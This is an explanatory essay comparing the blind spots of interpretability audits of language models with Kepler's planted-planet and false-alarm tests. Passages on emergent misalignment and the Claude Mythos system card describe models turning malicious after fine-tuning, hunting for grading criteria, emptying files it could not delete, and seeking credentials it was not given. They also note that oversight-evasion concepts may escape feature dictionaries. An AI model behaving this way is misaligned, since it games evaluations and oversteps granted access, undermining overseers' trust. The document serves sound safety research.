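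The groups' names were less reliable than the effects of switching them off. Switching off a group named "urgent medication reminders" stopped all the harmful replies, but Arora and colleagues think this group handles instruction-following in general. A reviewer who relied on the name would have misunderstood what the group does.

### Grouping by response to new prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a system that sorts features with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five new prompts about the concepts in the original one, and the system records where each feature is active on them. In the Dallas graph, one feature is active on "is" and looks like a feature for that word. On the new prompts, it is also active on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the system calls it "Say (capital)".

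The rules divide features into four roles: those for one particular word, a family of related words or a broader relationship, and those that promote a word. Features with the same role and name form a group. A researcher can trace each assignment to a specific threshold and change that threshold, which is harder with a language model's judgement. But the researchers set the thresholds by hand on a few trial graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on them.

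For the Dallas graph, the system put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A human annotation of the same graph has 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for the human-made groups, but someone checking them would have to read many more features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by turning down those for a state such as Indiana, turning up those for Texas, and checking whether Gemma's answer changed to "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. The comparison covers only the Texas groups, because no human annotations existed for the other states. Random features never produced this change, and the most influential features produced it for at most six states, so the effect depended on choosing the right features.

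Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the swap worked 73% of the time. The researchers had developed the method on this question. On new questions, the success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. A swap counted as successful if it worked with any of seven combinations of groups, at a strength adjusted for that pair. Random features, tested the same way, succeeded in at most 8% of cases.

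All of these questions require two steps of factual recall, like the capitals questions in the other two studies. The three methods have mostly recovered a kind of circuit that people had already worked out.

### Reading only what changed

When developers train a model further, reviewers can compare it with the earlier version and read only the features whose activity changed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized set of examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad advice on one subject can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

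The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, producing nine misaligned models. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average increase. They then turned up each of the top 1,000 in the original GPT-4o and measured how many of its answers became malicious. They kept the ten features that had the strongest effect without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Turning these ten down made the misaligned models less malicious.

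| Stage | Features left | Time to read them at 0.8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 2.1 million | 28,000 hours |
| Largest increase after fine-tuning | 1,000 | 13 hours |
| Strongest effect on behaviour | 10 | 8 minutes |

People had to interpret only the last ten features, with help from descriptions by OpenAI's o3. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters the model already learned from its original training text, and that these characters also behave badly in other situations.

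Of the ten features, the toxic persona ranked 10th by increase in activity, the three strongest sarcasm features ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. Testing only the top 200 would have found four of the ten. None were in the last 400 places, so the limit of 1,000 was probably generous. But the researchers didn't test features outside the list, and a feature whose activity hardly changed could still have a strong effect.

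The toxic persona also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the models still gave no malicious answers on the test. Misalignment began only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

This procedure requires knowing the problem in advance, because the prompts have to provoke the behaviour and a grader has to recognize it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ranked the features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The four strongest features were all in the top 100, which a person could read in 80 minutes. But without a known behaviour to measure, the reader would have to recognize the important features from their descriptions, and might not find a feature for sarcasm alarming.

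The researchers call this a relatively straightforward audit. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most. Full training changes much more, for many reasons.

### Features that fell, and features that are new

The first ranking also left out every feature whose activity had decreased. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported a test of the 1,000 features whose activity had decreased most. The feature with the largest decrease is most active where the assistant's reply begins, and seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Increasing its activity reduced malicious answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

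Many of the best features in this group did not make the original model very malicious when turned down, so a search for features that can cause the problem would have missed them. The limit of 1,000 also looks too tight here, because the ten strongest features included those ranked 860th and 950th. There may well be others just beyond the end of the list.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), considered features that changed in either direction, but only the top 200 in each direction for each subject. In OpenAI's two rankings, this limit would have kept only four of the ten strongest features on each side. The researchers then chose among the candidates by reading their descriptions, giving priority to subjects such as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm, as earlier studies had done. This method is quick but favours features similar to those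 already found.

Reviewers might instead want to read features that exist in only one of the two models. They can look for these with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings. Reviewers may therefore find that the features they most want to read are the hardest to interpret.

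### What developers report before release

Some developers now include interpretability in their system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes trying sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview explains how the company chose features and transcripts for people to read.

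Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). To find features for each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without it. Researchers added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

During training, the team regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activity. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team removed clusters with a harmless cause, such as a fictional character who deceives someone, and people read the most concerning of the rest.

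The first filter can let through a lot of ordinary material. If the reference set resembles the training transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. If a hypothetical 50 features flagged transcripts independently, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag. The share would be lower if the features were related, because they would often flag the same transcripts. Most of the selection may therefore depend on Claude's clustering and the filtering after it. The card doesn't report how many transcripts passed each stage, or whether anyone read a random sample of those that didn't.

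The procedure found behaviour worth reading about. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria of its task. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so, and it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. Without a test on planted behaviours, the share of such cases that the procedure finds is unknown. The list of concepts also limits the search, because people can add a feature for an unforeseen problem only after someone has come across that problem in a transcript.

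A feature's description may not show whether the feature encourages or discourages a behaviour. Anthropic studied a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Turning a feature for "unsafe and risky code" either up or down made this less likely. When it was turned up, the model more often refused to continue, and when it was turned down, the model stuck to ordinary methods. In other cases, a moderate increase encouraged the bad behaviour and a larger one prevented it. High feature activity is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't establish that the feature caused the behaviour.

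The Mythos work also casts doubt on choosing features by how much they changed. OpenAI's ranking had worked well after a short fine-tuning run, but over Claude's much longer training, Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so a feature could become more important without becoming more active. In some cases, the researchers found the source of an unwanted behaviour by simply searching the training data's text for the commands or phrases involved.

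## Kepler: measuring what an automatic review misses

The share of unusual objects that the search of Hubble's archive missed is unknown. Astronomers working on the Kepler space telescope, which looked for planets around other stars, used an injection test to measure what share of planets their software missed. They added artificial planet signals to the data and checked how many the software found. They also ran the software on data altered to contain almost no real planets, to see how often it mistook noise for a planet.

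### From dips in starlight to candidate signals

NASA launched Kepler in 2009. For four years, the telescope recorded the brightness of about 160,000 stars at a time, once every 29.4 minutes. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, the star dims slightly. A planet the size of Jupiter blocks about 1% of a Sun-like star's light, while one the size of Earth blocks 0.0084%, or 84 parts per million.

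A single dip that small is hard to tell from noise, so the software searched for at least three dips at regular intervals and combined them. The strength of the combined signal is roughly

$$\text{strength} \approx \frac{\text{depth of one dip}}{\text{noise}}\times\sqrt{\text{number of dips}}$$

The software reported signals with a strength above 7.1. For a typical Sun-like star of medium brightness, the noise was about 30 parts per million instead of the expected 20. A planet like Earth dims such a star by about 84 parts per million and transits four times in four years, so its signal would have a strength of about 84/30 × √4, or 5.6, which is too weak to be reported. With the expected noise, it would have reached 8.4. Planets like Earth are therefore at the limit of what Kepler could detect.

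Mission scientists had chosen 7.1 so that purely random noise would produce less than one false detection among all the stars. But much of the noise wasn't random. Some stars pulsate, and cosmic rays suddenly reduced the sensitivity of single pixels. Some of the detectors also produced drifting electronic patterns that changed with the telescope's temperature. Kepler rotated by 90 degrees about every three months, so each star returned to the same detector once per orbit of the Sun. As a result, these patterns often looked like a planet with Kepler's own orbital period of 372 days.

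*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes the mission's final catalogue. The search reported 32,534 signals, not counting 1,498 that a software error had let through. The catalogue lists 8,054 objects that might be planets or pairs of stars eclipsing each other, of which 4,034 are planet candidates. Most of the candidates can't be confirmed by other methods, because the stars are too faint and the planets too small.

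### Why the team replaced people with fixed rules

For the first five catalogues, people examined the signals one by one. According to *Planet Detection Metrics* (Coughlin 2017), software made some of the decisions for the sixth catalogue and all of them for the seventh. The eighth and last catalogue used an improved version of the same program, the Robovetter.

The Robovetter puts each signal through a series of tests with fixed thresholds, and one failure is enough to reject it. The tests look for four kinds of problem:

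- The dips don't have the shape of a transit, or too few of them are convincing.
- Two stars are eclipsing each other, which often produces deep and shallow dips in turn.
- The light that dims comes from a neighbouring star.
- The signal has the same timing as a brighter object elsewhere in the field, whose light has contaminated the measurement.

The team automated the decisions mainly so that it could measure their errors. This requires the same reviewer to judge both the real signals and a large set of test signals by the same standards. The main tests used about 74,000 signals. At one minute each, a person would need more than 1,200 hours to review them, and would have to start again whenever the team changed a rule. People might also become stricter or more careless as they worked, so their error rate on the test wouldn't necessarily apply to the catalogue. The Robovetter completes a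 full run in a few minutes, although some of the measurements it uses take weeks to compute.

Fixed rules make some obvious mistakes. The Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets. One was Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that orbits its star in 20 hours, which it rejected because an earlier processing step had distorted the shape of the planet's transits. It also rejected Kepler-62f, which had only four transits. The rules require at least three, but one of the four was at the edge of a gap in the data and another looked like detector noise, so only two counted.

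The team left these planets marked as false positives. It had measured the error rates of the automatic rules, and those rates would no longer apply to the catalogue if astronomers corrected the mistakes they happened to notice. Astronomers can use the rates to correct the total number of planets, but not to tell which rejected signals were real.

### Planted planets

To measure completeness, the team added one artificial planet to the data for each of 146,294 stars. They altered the recorded pixels so that the artificial transits went through every later step of the processing. The planets had orbital periods of up to 500 days, and half had radii less than twice Earth's. The search recovered 45,377 of these signals with roughly the right period and timing. The Robovetter then accepted 85.2% of those, or about 38,700.

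A real planet can therefore be lost in two places. Search completeness is the share of planets that the search reports, and vetting completeness is the share of those that the Robovetter accepts. As in Euclid's search for lenses, the two multiply:

$$C = C_{\text{search}} \times C_{\text{vetting}} = \frac{45{,}377}{146{,}294}\times 0.852 \approx 0.31 \times 0.852 \approx 0.26$$

Testing the Robovetter alone would have suggested that the process missed only 15% of the planted planets, when it actually missed 74%. The team deliberately planted many planets that were too small to detect, to find out where detection begins to fail, so Kepler didn't necessarily miss 74% of the real planets that crossed their stars. The rates are useful only when astronomers compare real planets with planted ones of similar period and signal strength.

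Adding one simulated planet per star also can't show how much the detection rate varies from star to star. In another test, the team added many artificial transits directly to each star's brightness record and ran only the search. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Simulated Data for Completeness and Reliability* lists about 600,000 injections for each star in some small groups, and about 2,000 each for more than 32,000 stars in the largest group. The results differed considerably between stars.

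Astronomers use completeness to estimate how many planets each detection represents. They also have to allow for planets that never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. Only about one in 200 planets with an orbit like Earth's around a star like the Sun does so. If the search found 40% of these transiting planets and the Robovetter accepted 75% of those (both percentages are invented), each accepted planet would represent 1/(0.40 × 0.75 × 0.005), or about 670 planets. Mistaking one noise signal for a planet would therefore add about 670 planets to the estimate.

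### Data with almost no real transits

Planted planets can't show how often the Robovetter accepts noise, so the team used two methods to make data with the same noise but no planets.

In the first test, the Kepler team set the average level of each star's brightness record to zero, then inverted the record by multiplying it by −1. Transits became brief increases in brightness, which the search ignores. Noise that rises and falls symmetrically, such as the drifting detector patterns, looks much the same upside down and still produces false alarms. Sudden losses of pixel sensitivity no longer produce them, because inversion turns the losses into gains.

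In the second test, they scrambled the order of the observations. They put the fourth year first, then the third, the second and the first, and left the final three months in place. A planet's transits no longer came at regular intervals, so the search shouldn't combine them. Unrelated glitches could still line up by chance, as they do in the real data. Scrambling reproduces the broad excess of signals at long periods, but it produces too few near 372 days, which inversion reproduces better.

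Neither method removes every trace of real transits. Inversion turns the raised edges of an eclipse into dips, and scrambling can line up a real transit with noise. The team therefore removed signals from stars with known eclipses or possible planets. The Robovetter is very good at rejecting inverted transits, so leaving them in would have made it look better than it is. This left 28,735 signals, 14,953 inverted and 13,782 scrambled. The Robovetter accepted 119 of them and rejected the rest, or 99.6%. The team calls this share the Robovetter's effectiveness, E.

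### Why rejecting 99% isn't always enough

As with Euclid's lenses, reliability depends on how rare the real objects are as well as on how many false ones the software rejects.

The number of false alarms in the real data is unknown, but the number of rejected signals is known. If nearly all of those are false alarms, and the Robovetter rejects a share E of all false alarms, the total number of false alarms is N_rejected/E. The number it accepts by mistake is the difference:

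$$\frac{N_{\text{rejected}}}{E} - N_{\text{rejected}} = N_{\text{rejected}}\,\frac{1-E}{E}$$

Dividing by the number of accepted signals gives the share that are false, and subtracting that from 1 gives the reliability:

$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{rejected}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}}\cdot\frac{1-E}{E}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 false alarms and E is 99%. The Robovetter rejects 9,900 and accepts 100. If it also accepts 50 real planets, it has accepted 150 signals in all, and the reliability is

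$$R = 1 - \frac{9{,}900}{150}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 1 - \frac{100}{150} \approx 33\%$$

The table shows how this changes with the number of real planets and with E. All the numbers are invented.

| False alarms | E | Real planets accepted | False alarms accepted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
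| 10,000 | 99.9% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The same rules are highly reliable where planets are common but mostly wrong where they are rare. A small error in E also has a large effect there. If E is really 99% but the tests give 98%, the formula gives an impossible reliability of −35% for the second row.

### What the tests found

| Signals | Vetting completeness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 97% |
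| Periods under 100 days | above 85% | above 98% |
| Periods of 200 to 500 days, strength below 10, all stars | 73.5% | 37.2% |
| The same, only stars broadly like the Sun | 76.7% | 50.5% |

The completeness figures cover only the Robovetter. Planets that the search never reported are missing from all of them.

The overall reliability of 97% mostly reflects the many candidates with short periods. Among the weak, long-period signals, which is where a planet like Earth would appear, about six in ten candidates are probably noise. The Robovetter still rejected 98.8% of the test signals in this group. These figures imply that it rejected about 50 signals in the actual data for each one it accepted, so the small share of false alarms it accepted outnumbered the planets. Results are better for stars broadly like the Sun because the full sample includes giant stars, whose brightness varies more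 on the timescale of a transit.

These reliability figures cover only false alarms from noise and variable stars. Eclipsing stars can also look like planets, and when the signal is weak, the evidence that would distinguish them is often too faint to see. The team therefore also tested the Robovetter on artificial eclipses and off-target transits. It accepted 3.9% of the objects that astronomers had already established were not planets.

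### Trading completeness for reliability

Users of the catalogue may want a different balance. Someone booking time on another telescope needs candidates that are probably real, while someone looking for rare planets may accept more false alarms. Thompson and colleagues therefore gave each signal a disposition score between 0 and 1. They ran the Robovetter 10,000 times, each time randomly varying the measurements within their uncertainties. The score is the share of runs in which the Robovetter accepted the signal. A signal that easily passes every test scores close to 1, while one that barely passes several tests scores much lower.

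For the weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, keeping only those that score above 0.6 raises reliability from 37% to 85% but lowers completeness from 73.5% to a little over 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 also removes an excess of candidates near Kepler's own orbital period, which is a sign of false alarms.

The score measures how close a signal came to failing the tests, not the probability that it is a planet. Some noise passes the tests by a wide margin. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) reports that false alarms in the inverted and scrambled data scored as high as 0.923.

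If reliability and completeness are measured correctly, the estimated number of real planets shouldn't depend on the threshold. That estimate is the number of accepted signals times reliability, divided by completeness. In the invented example, 150 accepted signals with a reliability of 33% and a completeness of 73.5% correspond to about 68 planets. A stricter threshold with a reliability of 85% and a completeness of 50% would accept 40 signals, 34 of them real planets, and 40 × 0.85/0.50 is again 68. In the real catalogue, the corrected number changed by only about one standard error as Thompson and colleagues varied the threshold.

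### Four catalogues from the same data

Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020) took this check further in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*. They changed the Robovetter's thresholds to produce three more catalogues, reran the planted, inverted and scrambled signals for each, and estimated the number of planets per star. The table shows these estimates for planets with orbital periods of 50 to 400 days and radii of 0.75 to 2.5 times Earth's. All include a correction for completeness.

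| Catalogue | Without reliability correction | With reliability correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter thresholds | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Official catalogue | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Looser thresholds | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Thresholds tuned to keep rejected signals that experts thought might be planets | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Without the correction, the highest of the four estimates is 1.8 times the lowest, and for some narrower ranges of size and period they differ by more than a factor of three. With the correction, they agree within their uncertainties. The looser thresholds added 14 candidates in this range, and only five looked plausible when the researchers inspected them by eye, but the corrected estimate barely changed. But the agreement doesn't rule out errors in the test data, because all four estimates rely on the same tests.

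Removing candidates with low scores worked less well than correcting for reliability. With a score threshold of 0.9, the four estimates were further apart than with the reliability correction alone, because fewer candidates were left to count. Bryson and colleagues recommend keeping the weaker candidates and correcting for their reliability. They also changed how they calculated reliability, because their earlier method gave negative values for the looser catalogue. The new method estimates E and the rate of false alarms together and allows only results between 0 and 1.

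The correction has the largest effect on planets most like Earth. In the 2019 study, Bryson and colleagues estimated that stars have an average of 0.034 planets within 20% of Earth's size and orbital period. Correcting for false alarms from noise lowered this to 0.023, and also correcting for eclipsing stars lowered it to 0.015. Using older measurements of the stars' sizes raised the corrected estimate to 0.027, so the choice of star catalogue mattered about as much as the corrections.

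Low reliability also casts doubt on individual planets. Astronomers had counted many weak candidates as confirmed after calculating that a planet was much more likely than an eclipsing pair of stars. *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection* (2018) argues that this calculation isn't enough, because instrumental false alarms outnumber planets among weak long-period signals. Its main example is Kepler-452b, a planet often compared with Earth. The signal has a period of 385 days and a strength of 7.6, just above the threshold. *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* (2019) extended the analysis to all small confirmed planets with long periods. Several no longer met the usual standard of 99% certainty.

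### Noise that differs and planets nobody planted

The reliability figures depend on how closely the test noise resembles the real noise. Thompson and colleagues compared how often particular Robovetter tests rejected real and simulated signals. They found the same general pattern, but the rates differed by up to 40% in some period ranges. For the weak long-period signals, they also calculated reliability separately for each kind of test data.

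| Test data | Share of false alarms rejected | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 98.5% | 24% |
| Both | 98.8% | 37% |
| Scrambled | 99.1% | 51% |

A difference of 0.6 percentage points in E doubles the estimated reliability. Thompson and colleagues think the true value is probably between the two extremes. If the real data contain kinds of false alarm that neither method reproduces, the reliability figures are too high. Bryson and colleagues think such false alarms exist but make up a small part of the total.

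The team also used the test signals to help set the Robovetter's thresholds, which could make the measured error rates slightly too low. The effect is probably small, because there were few thresholds and tens of thousands of signals. The team later scrambled the data in two other orders, and the NASA Exoplanet Archive provides the Robovetter's results for both, so astronomers can check the false-alarm rate on signals that weren't used to set the thresholds.

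A more basic limitation is that the team could plant only the kinds of planet it had thought to simulate. The artificial transits were symmetrical and evenly spaced, but real ones can be lopsided if the planet's orbit is elongated, or come early or late if another planet pulls on it. The Robovetter may reject such planets more often than the tests suggest.

Planets that orbit a pair of stars are an extreme case. The stars move around each other, so the timing and shape of the transits vary in complicated ways, and the search for regular dips doesn't work. Astronomers had confirmed several of these planets by other means, but none are in the final catalogue. The measured completeness applies only to planets with regular transits, so it doesn't account for this loss.

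### Planet Hunters

People can recognize a dip without knowing when the next one is due. In December 2010, the Planet Hunters website began showing volunteers the brightness records of Kepler stars and asking them to draw a box around anything that looked like a transit. Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (2012), in *Planet Hunters*, analysed the results for the first 33.5 days of Kepler data. More than 24,000 volunteers had examined about 156,000 stars, with an average of ten people looking at each.

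Schwamb and colleagues measured the volunteers' completeness with planted transits too. They made 6,494 artificial records of planets with 2 to 15 times Earth's radius and periods of up to 15 days. The site told volunteers that a record was artificial only after they had answered. As in Galaxy Zoo, the researchers gave more weight to volunteers who agreed with the others, but they also considered how many planted transits each volunteer had found. A smaller group of 137 volunteers then checked the most promising records for at least two transits.

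The two rounds together recovered at least 85% of planted planets with four or more times Earth's radius, 75% of those with three to four times, and 40% of those with two to three times. An Earth-sized planet would be nearly impossible to find this way, because each dip is too small to see in the noise and people can't add the dips together as the software does.

The researchers also checked how many of Kepler's known candidates the volunteers had found. For large planets, the detection rates for candidates and planted planets were similar. For planets with two to three times Earth's radius, the volunteers had found only 20% of the candidates, half the rate for planted ones. The rates differed because the researchers had spread their planted planets evenly across that range, while the candidates tended to be smaller. A planet with 2.9 times Earth's radius blocks nearly twice as much light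 as one with 2.1 times. For dips of equal depth, the detection rates were statistically consistent. An injection test can therefore misestimate completeness even if each planted signal is realistic, because the mix of signals also has to match.

Volunteers may also have behaved differently during the test, as in Galaxy Zoo. The researchers added most of the artificial records after the site had moved to newer data, which had visible gaps, so an experienced volunteer might have suspected that a record without gaps was a test. The researchers think this had little effect because most people classified only a few records.

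After the second round, 1,220 records remained. The researchers removed known planet candidates and eclipsing stars, which left 75 to inspect. Of these, 23 didn't show repeated transits, 18 had dips that didn't recur in later data, and 27 were probably eclipsing stars. The last seven were planet candidates missing from the list the Kepler team published in February 2011.

Improved Kepler software later found all seven without the volunteers' help. The earlier version had searched each three-month block of data separately, while the new one combined the blocks. In at least one case, the original search had detected the signal, but an automatic vetting step rejected it after failing to fit a transit to it, so a better search alone would not have prevented the loss.

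The volunteers would probably have noticed most large planets that the software missed, but they found none that the improved version had missed. Schwamb and colleagues therefore conclude that Kepler's list of large planets with short periods is nearly complete. This reasoning doesn't cover planets that both people and software tend to miss, such as small ones around noisy stars.

Some surveys still use people for vetting and measure the vetters' errors separately. *The Multiband Imaging Survey for High-Alpha PlanetS (MISHAPS) I* (2024), a search for giant planets in the star cluster 47 Tucanae, added signals from two simulated transiting planets to each star's record. The researchers measured the share of these signals that their software detected, then the share of those detections that people accepted on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Planet Hunters. Researchers can therefore measure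 the completeness of human vetting too, if there are few enough test signals for people to inspect.

Schwamb and colleagues expected volunteers to remain useful for finding unusual planets, such as those with two suns or irregularly timed transits. Volunteers mark each dip in brightness separately, so they can notice a planet even if its transits don't repeat regularly or only one appears in the data.

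## What a list of features leaves out

Kepler's software could miss a planet during the search or the vetting that followed, and a review of a model's features can miss a concept at the same two stages. Most of the problems in the earlier interpretability sections occur during vetting, when people or models skip or misread features that are in the dictionary. But training a sparse autoencoder is also a search, and reviewers will miss any concept that the search didn't find, even if they read every feature correctly.

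### Same model, same text, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much these numbers affect the result. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, then paired each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder rows and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B.

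Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The nearest feature in the other dictionary was for word fragments, often from foreign words. Someone who read only that dictionary would not have learned that the citation feature existed.

The overlap between two independent searches can hint at how complete each one is. If p is the chance that a given feature appears in a dictionary, then on average

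$$\text{completeness} = \mathbb{E}[p] \qquad\qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[p]$$

The overlap between two dictionaries equals the share of all features that each one contains only if every feature has the same chance of appearing. If the chances were equal and the overlap were 42%, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of the features in one dictionary would be missing from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others, so the chances are very unequal and the overlap overstates completeness. Suppose 10,000 features always appear and another 100,000 each appear a tenth of the time. Two dictionaries would share 55% of their features, but each would contain only 18% of the total.

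This reasoning assumes that every feature is a separate thing in the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The individual directions in this unstable group differed between dictionaries, but together they covered much the same part of the space, as two maps can cover the same ground with grids drawn at different angles.

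The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data. They gave 80 features independent directions in a 32-dimensional space and put another 20 in a shared plane. The first group reappeared almost every time, but the second reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features mattered less. Descriptions of these features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Switching them off did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many because they were active less often. This is reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but an average over ordinary text can't show whether a particular feature matters in the few situations where it is active,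 and a safety review may be looking for those situations.

### Boroughs, elements and rare concepts

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for concepts the model was known to represent. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary of 34 million features.

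The researchers repeated the check on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often its name occurred in text like the autoencoder's training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working features, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

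A dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Reading each feature once, at 0.8 minutes per feature, would take about 6,700 person-years. Concepts that concern a safety reviewer, such as a particular way of evading oversight, could easily be that rare in ordinary text. The training text for these dictionaries also contained none of the formatted conversations that Anthropic uses to turn Claude into an assistant.

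A concept can be present in the reconstruction without having its own feature. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a reviewer going through the list one feature at a time would find no entry for it.

### Activity that no feature accounts for

The autoencoder's sum of features, x̂, never quite equals the model's activity, x. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the difference, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that a linear function of x, written Bx below, could predict about half of it. They then measured how much of the activity remained unexplained by the features and this prediction together:

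$$\text{nonlinear error} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

R² is the share of the variation in x that the sum in brackets accounts for. In the middle layers, with the number of active features per token held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error, so that part probably contains the missing features. The nonlinear part stayed about the same, and when Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the resulting features were harder to interpret.

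Leaving out the nonlinear part still worsened the model's predictions, by about as much as its size would suggest. A list of features may therefore always miss some of what the model computes, however long the list is. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a reviewer could flag passages with unusually large errors, where the list of active features is least complete.

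### Features with gaps

A concept can have a feature and still go undetected in some texts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A second feature, for the word "short", was active instead and had absorbed part of the first one's role. When the researchers switched the second feature off, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

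The sparsity penalty encourages features that combine a specific concept with a general one. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present with a strength of 1. Using a separate feature for each adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing along their sum rebuilds the activity equally well and adds only √2, or about 1.41. Since "short" always begins with S, training can lower the penalty by using the combined feature for that word and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive.

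Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025) also counts partial absorption and cases where several features take the general feature's place. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

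Reading a feature's description is unlikely to reveal which cases the feature misses. For example, a feature for deception might be inactive on forged invoices because a feature for invoice fraud activates instead. A reviewer who monitored only the deception feature would then miss every transcript about forged invoices.

### Testing a dictionary against known concepts

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a large language model, so researchers can measure a dictionary's overall completeness only on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data by choosing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them at a time. They trained four designs of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 features, on these sums and counted how many of the original directions each one recovered.

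When all directions were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When the researchers made some directions thousands of times rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered only 43%, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly everything they found was among the most common directions.

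All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in this second test, so good reconstruction did not indicate completeness. The percentages may not carry over to language models, whose concepts are related rather than random. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a more realistic artificial model, with 16,384 known features partly arranged in hierarchies. Its autoencoders have 4,096 features, so even a perfect one could give only a quarter of the known features their own entry.

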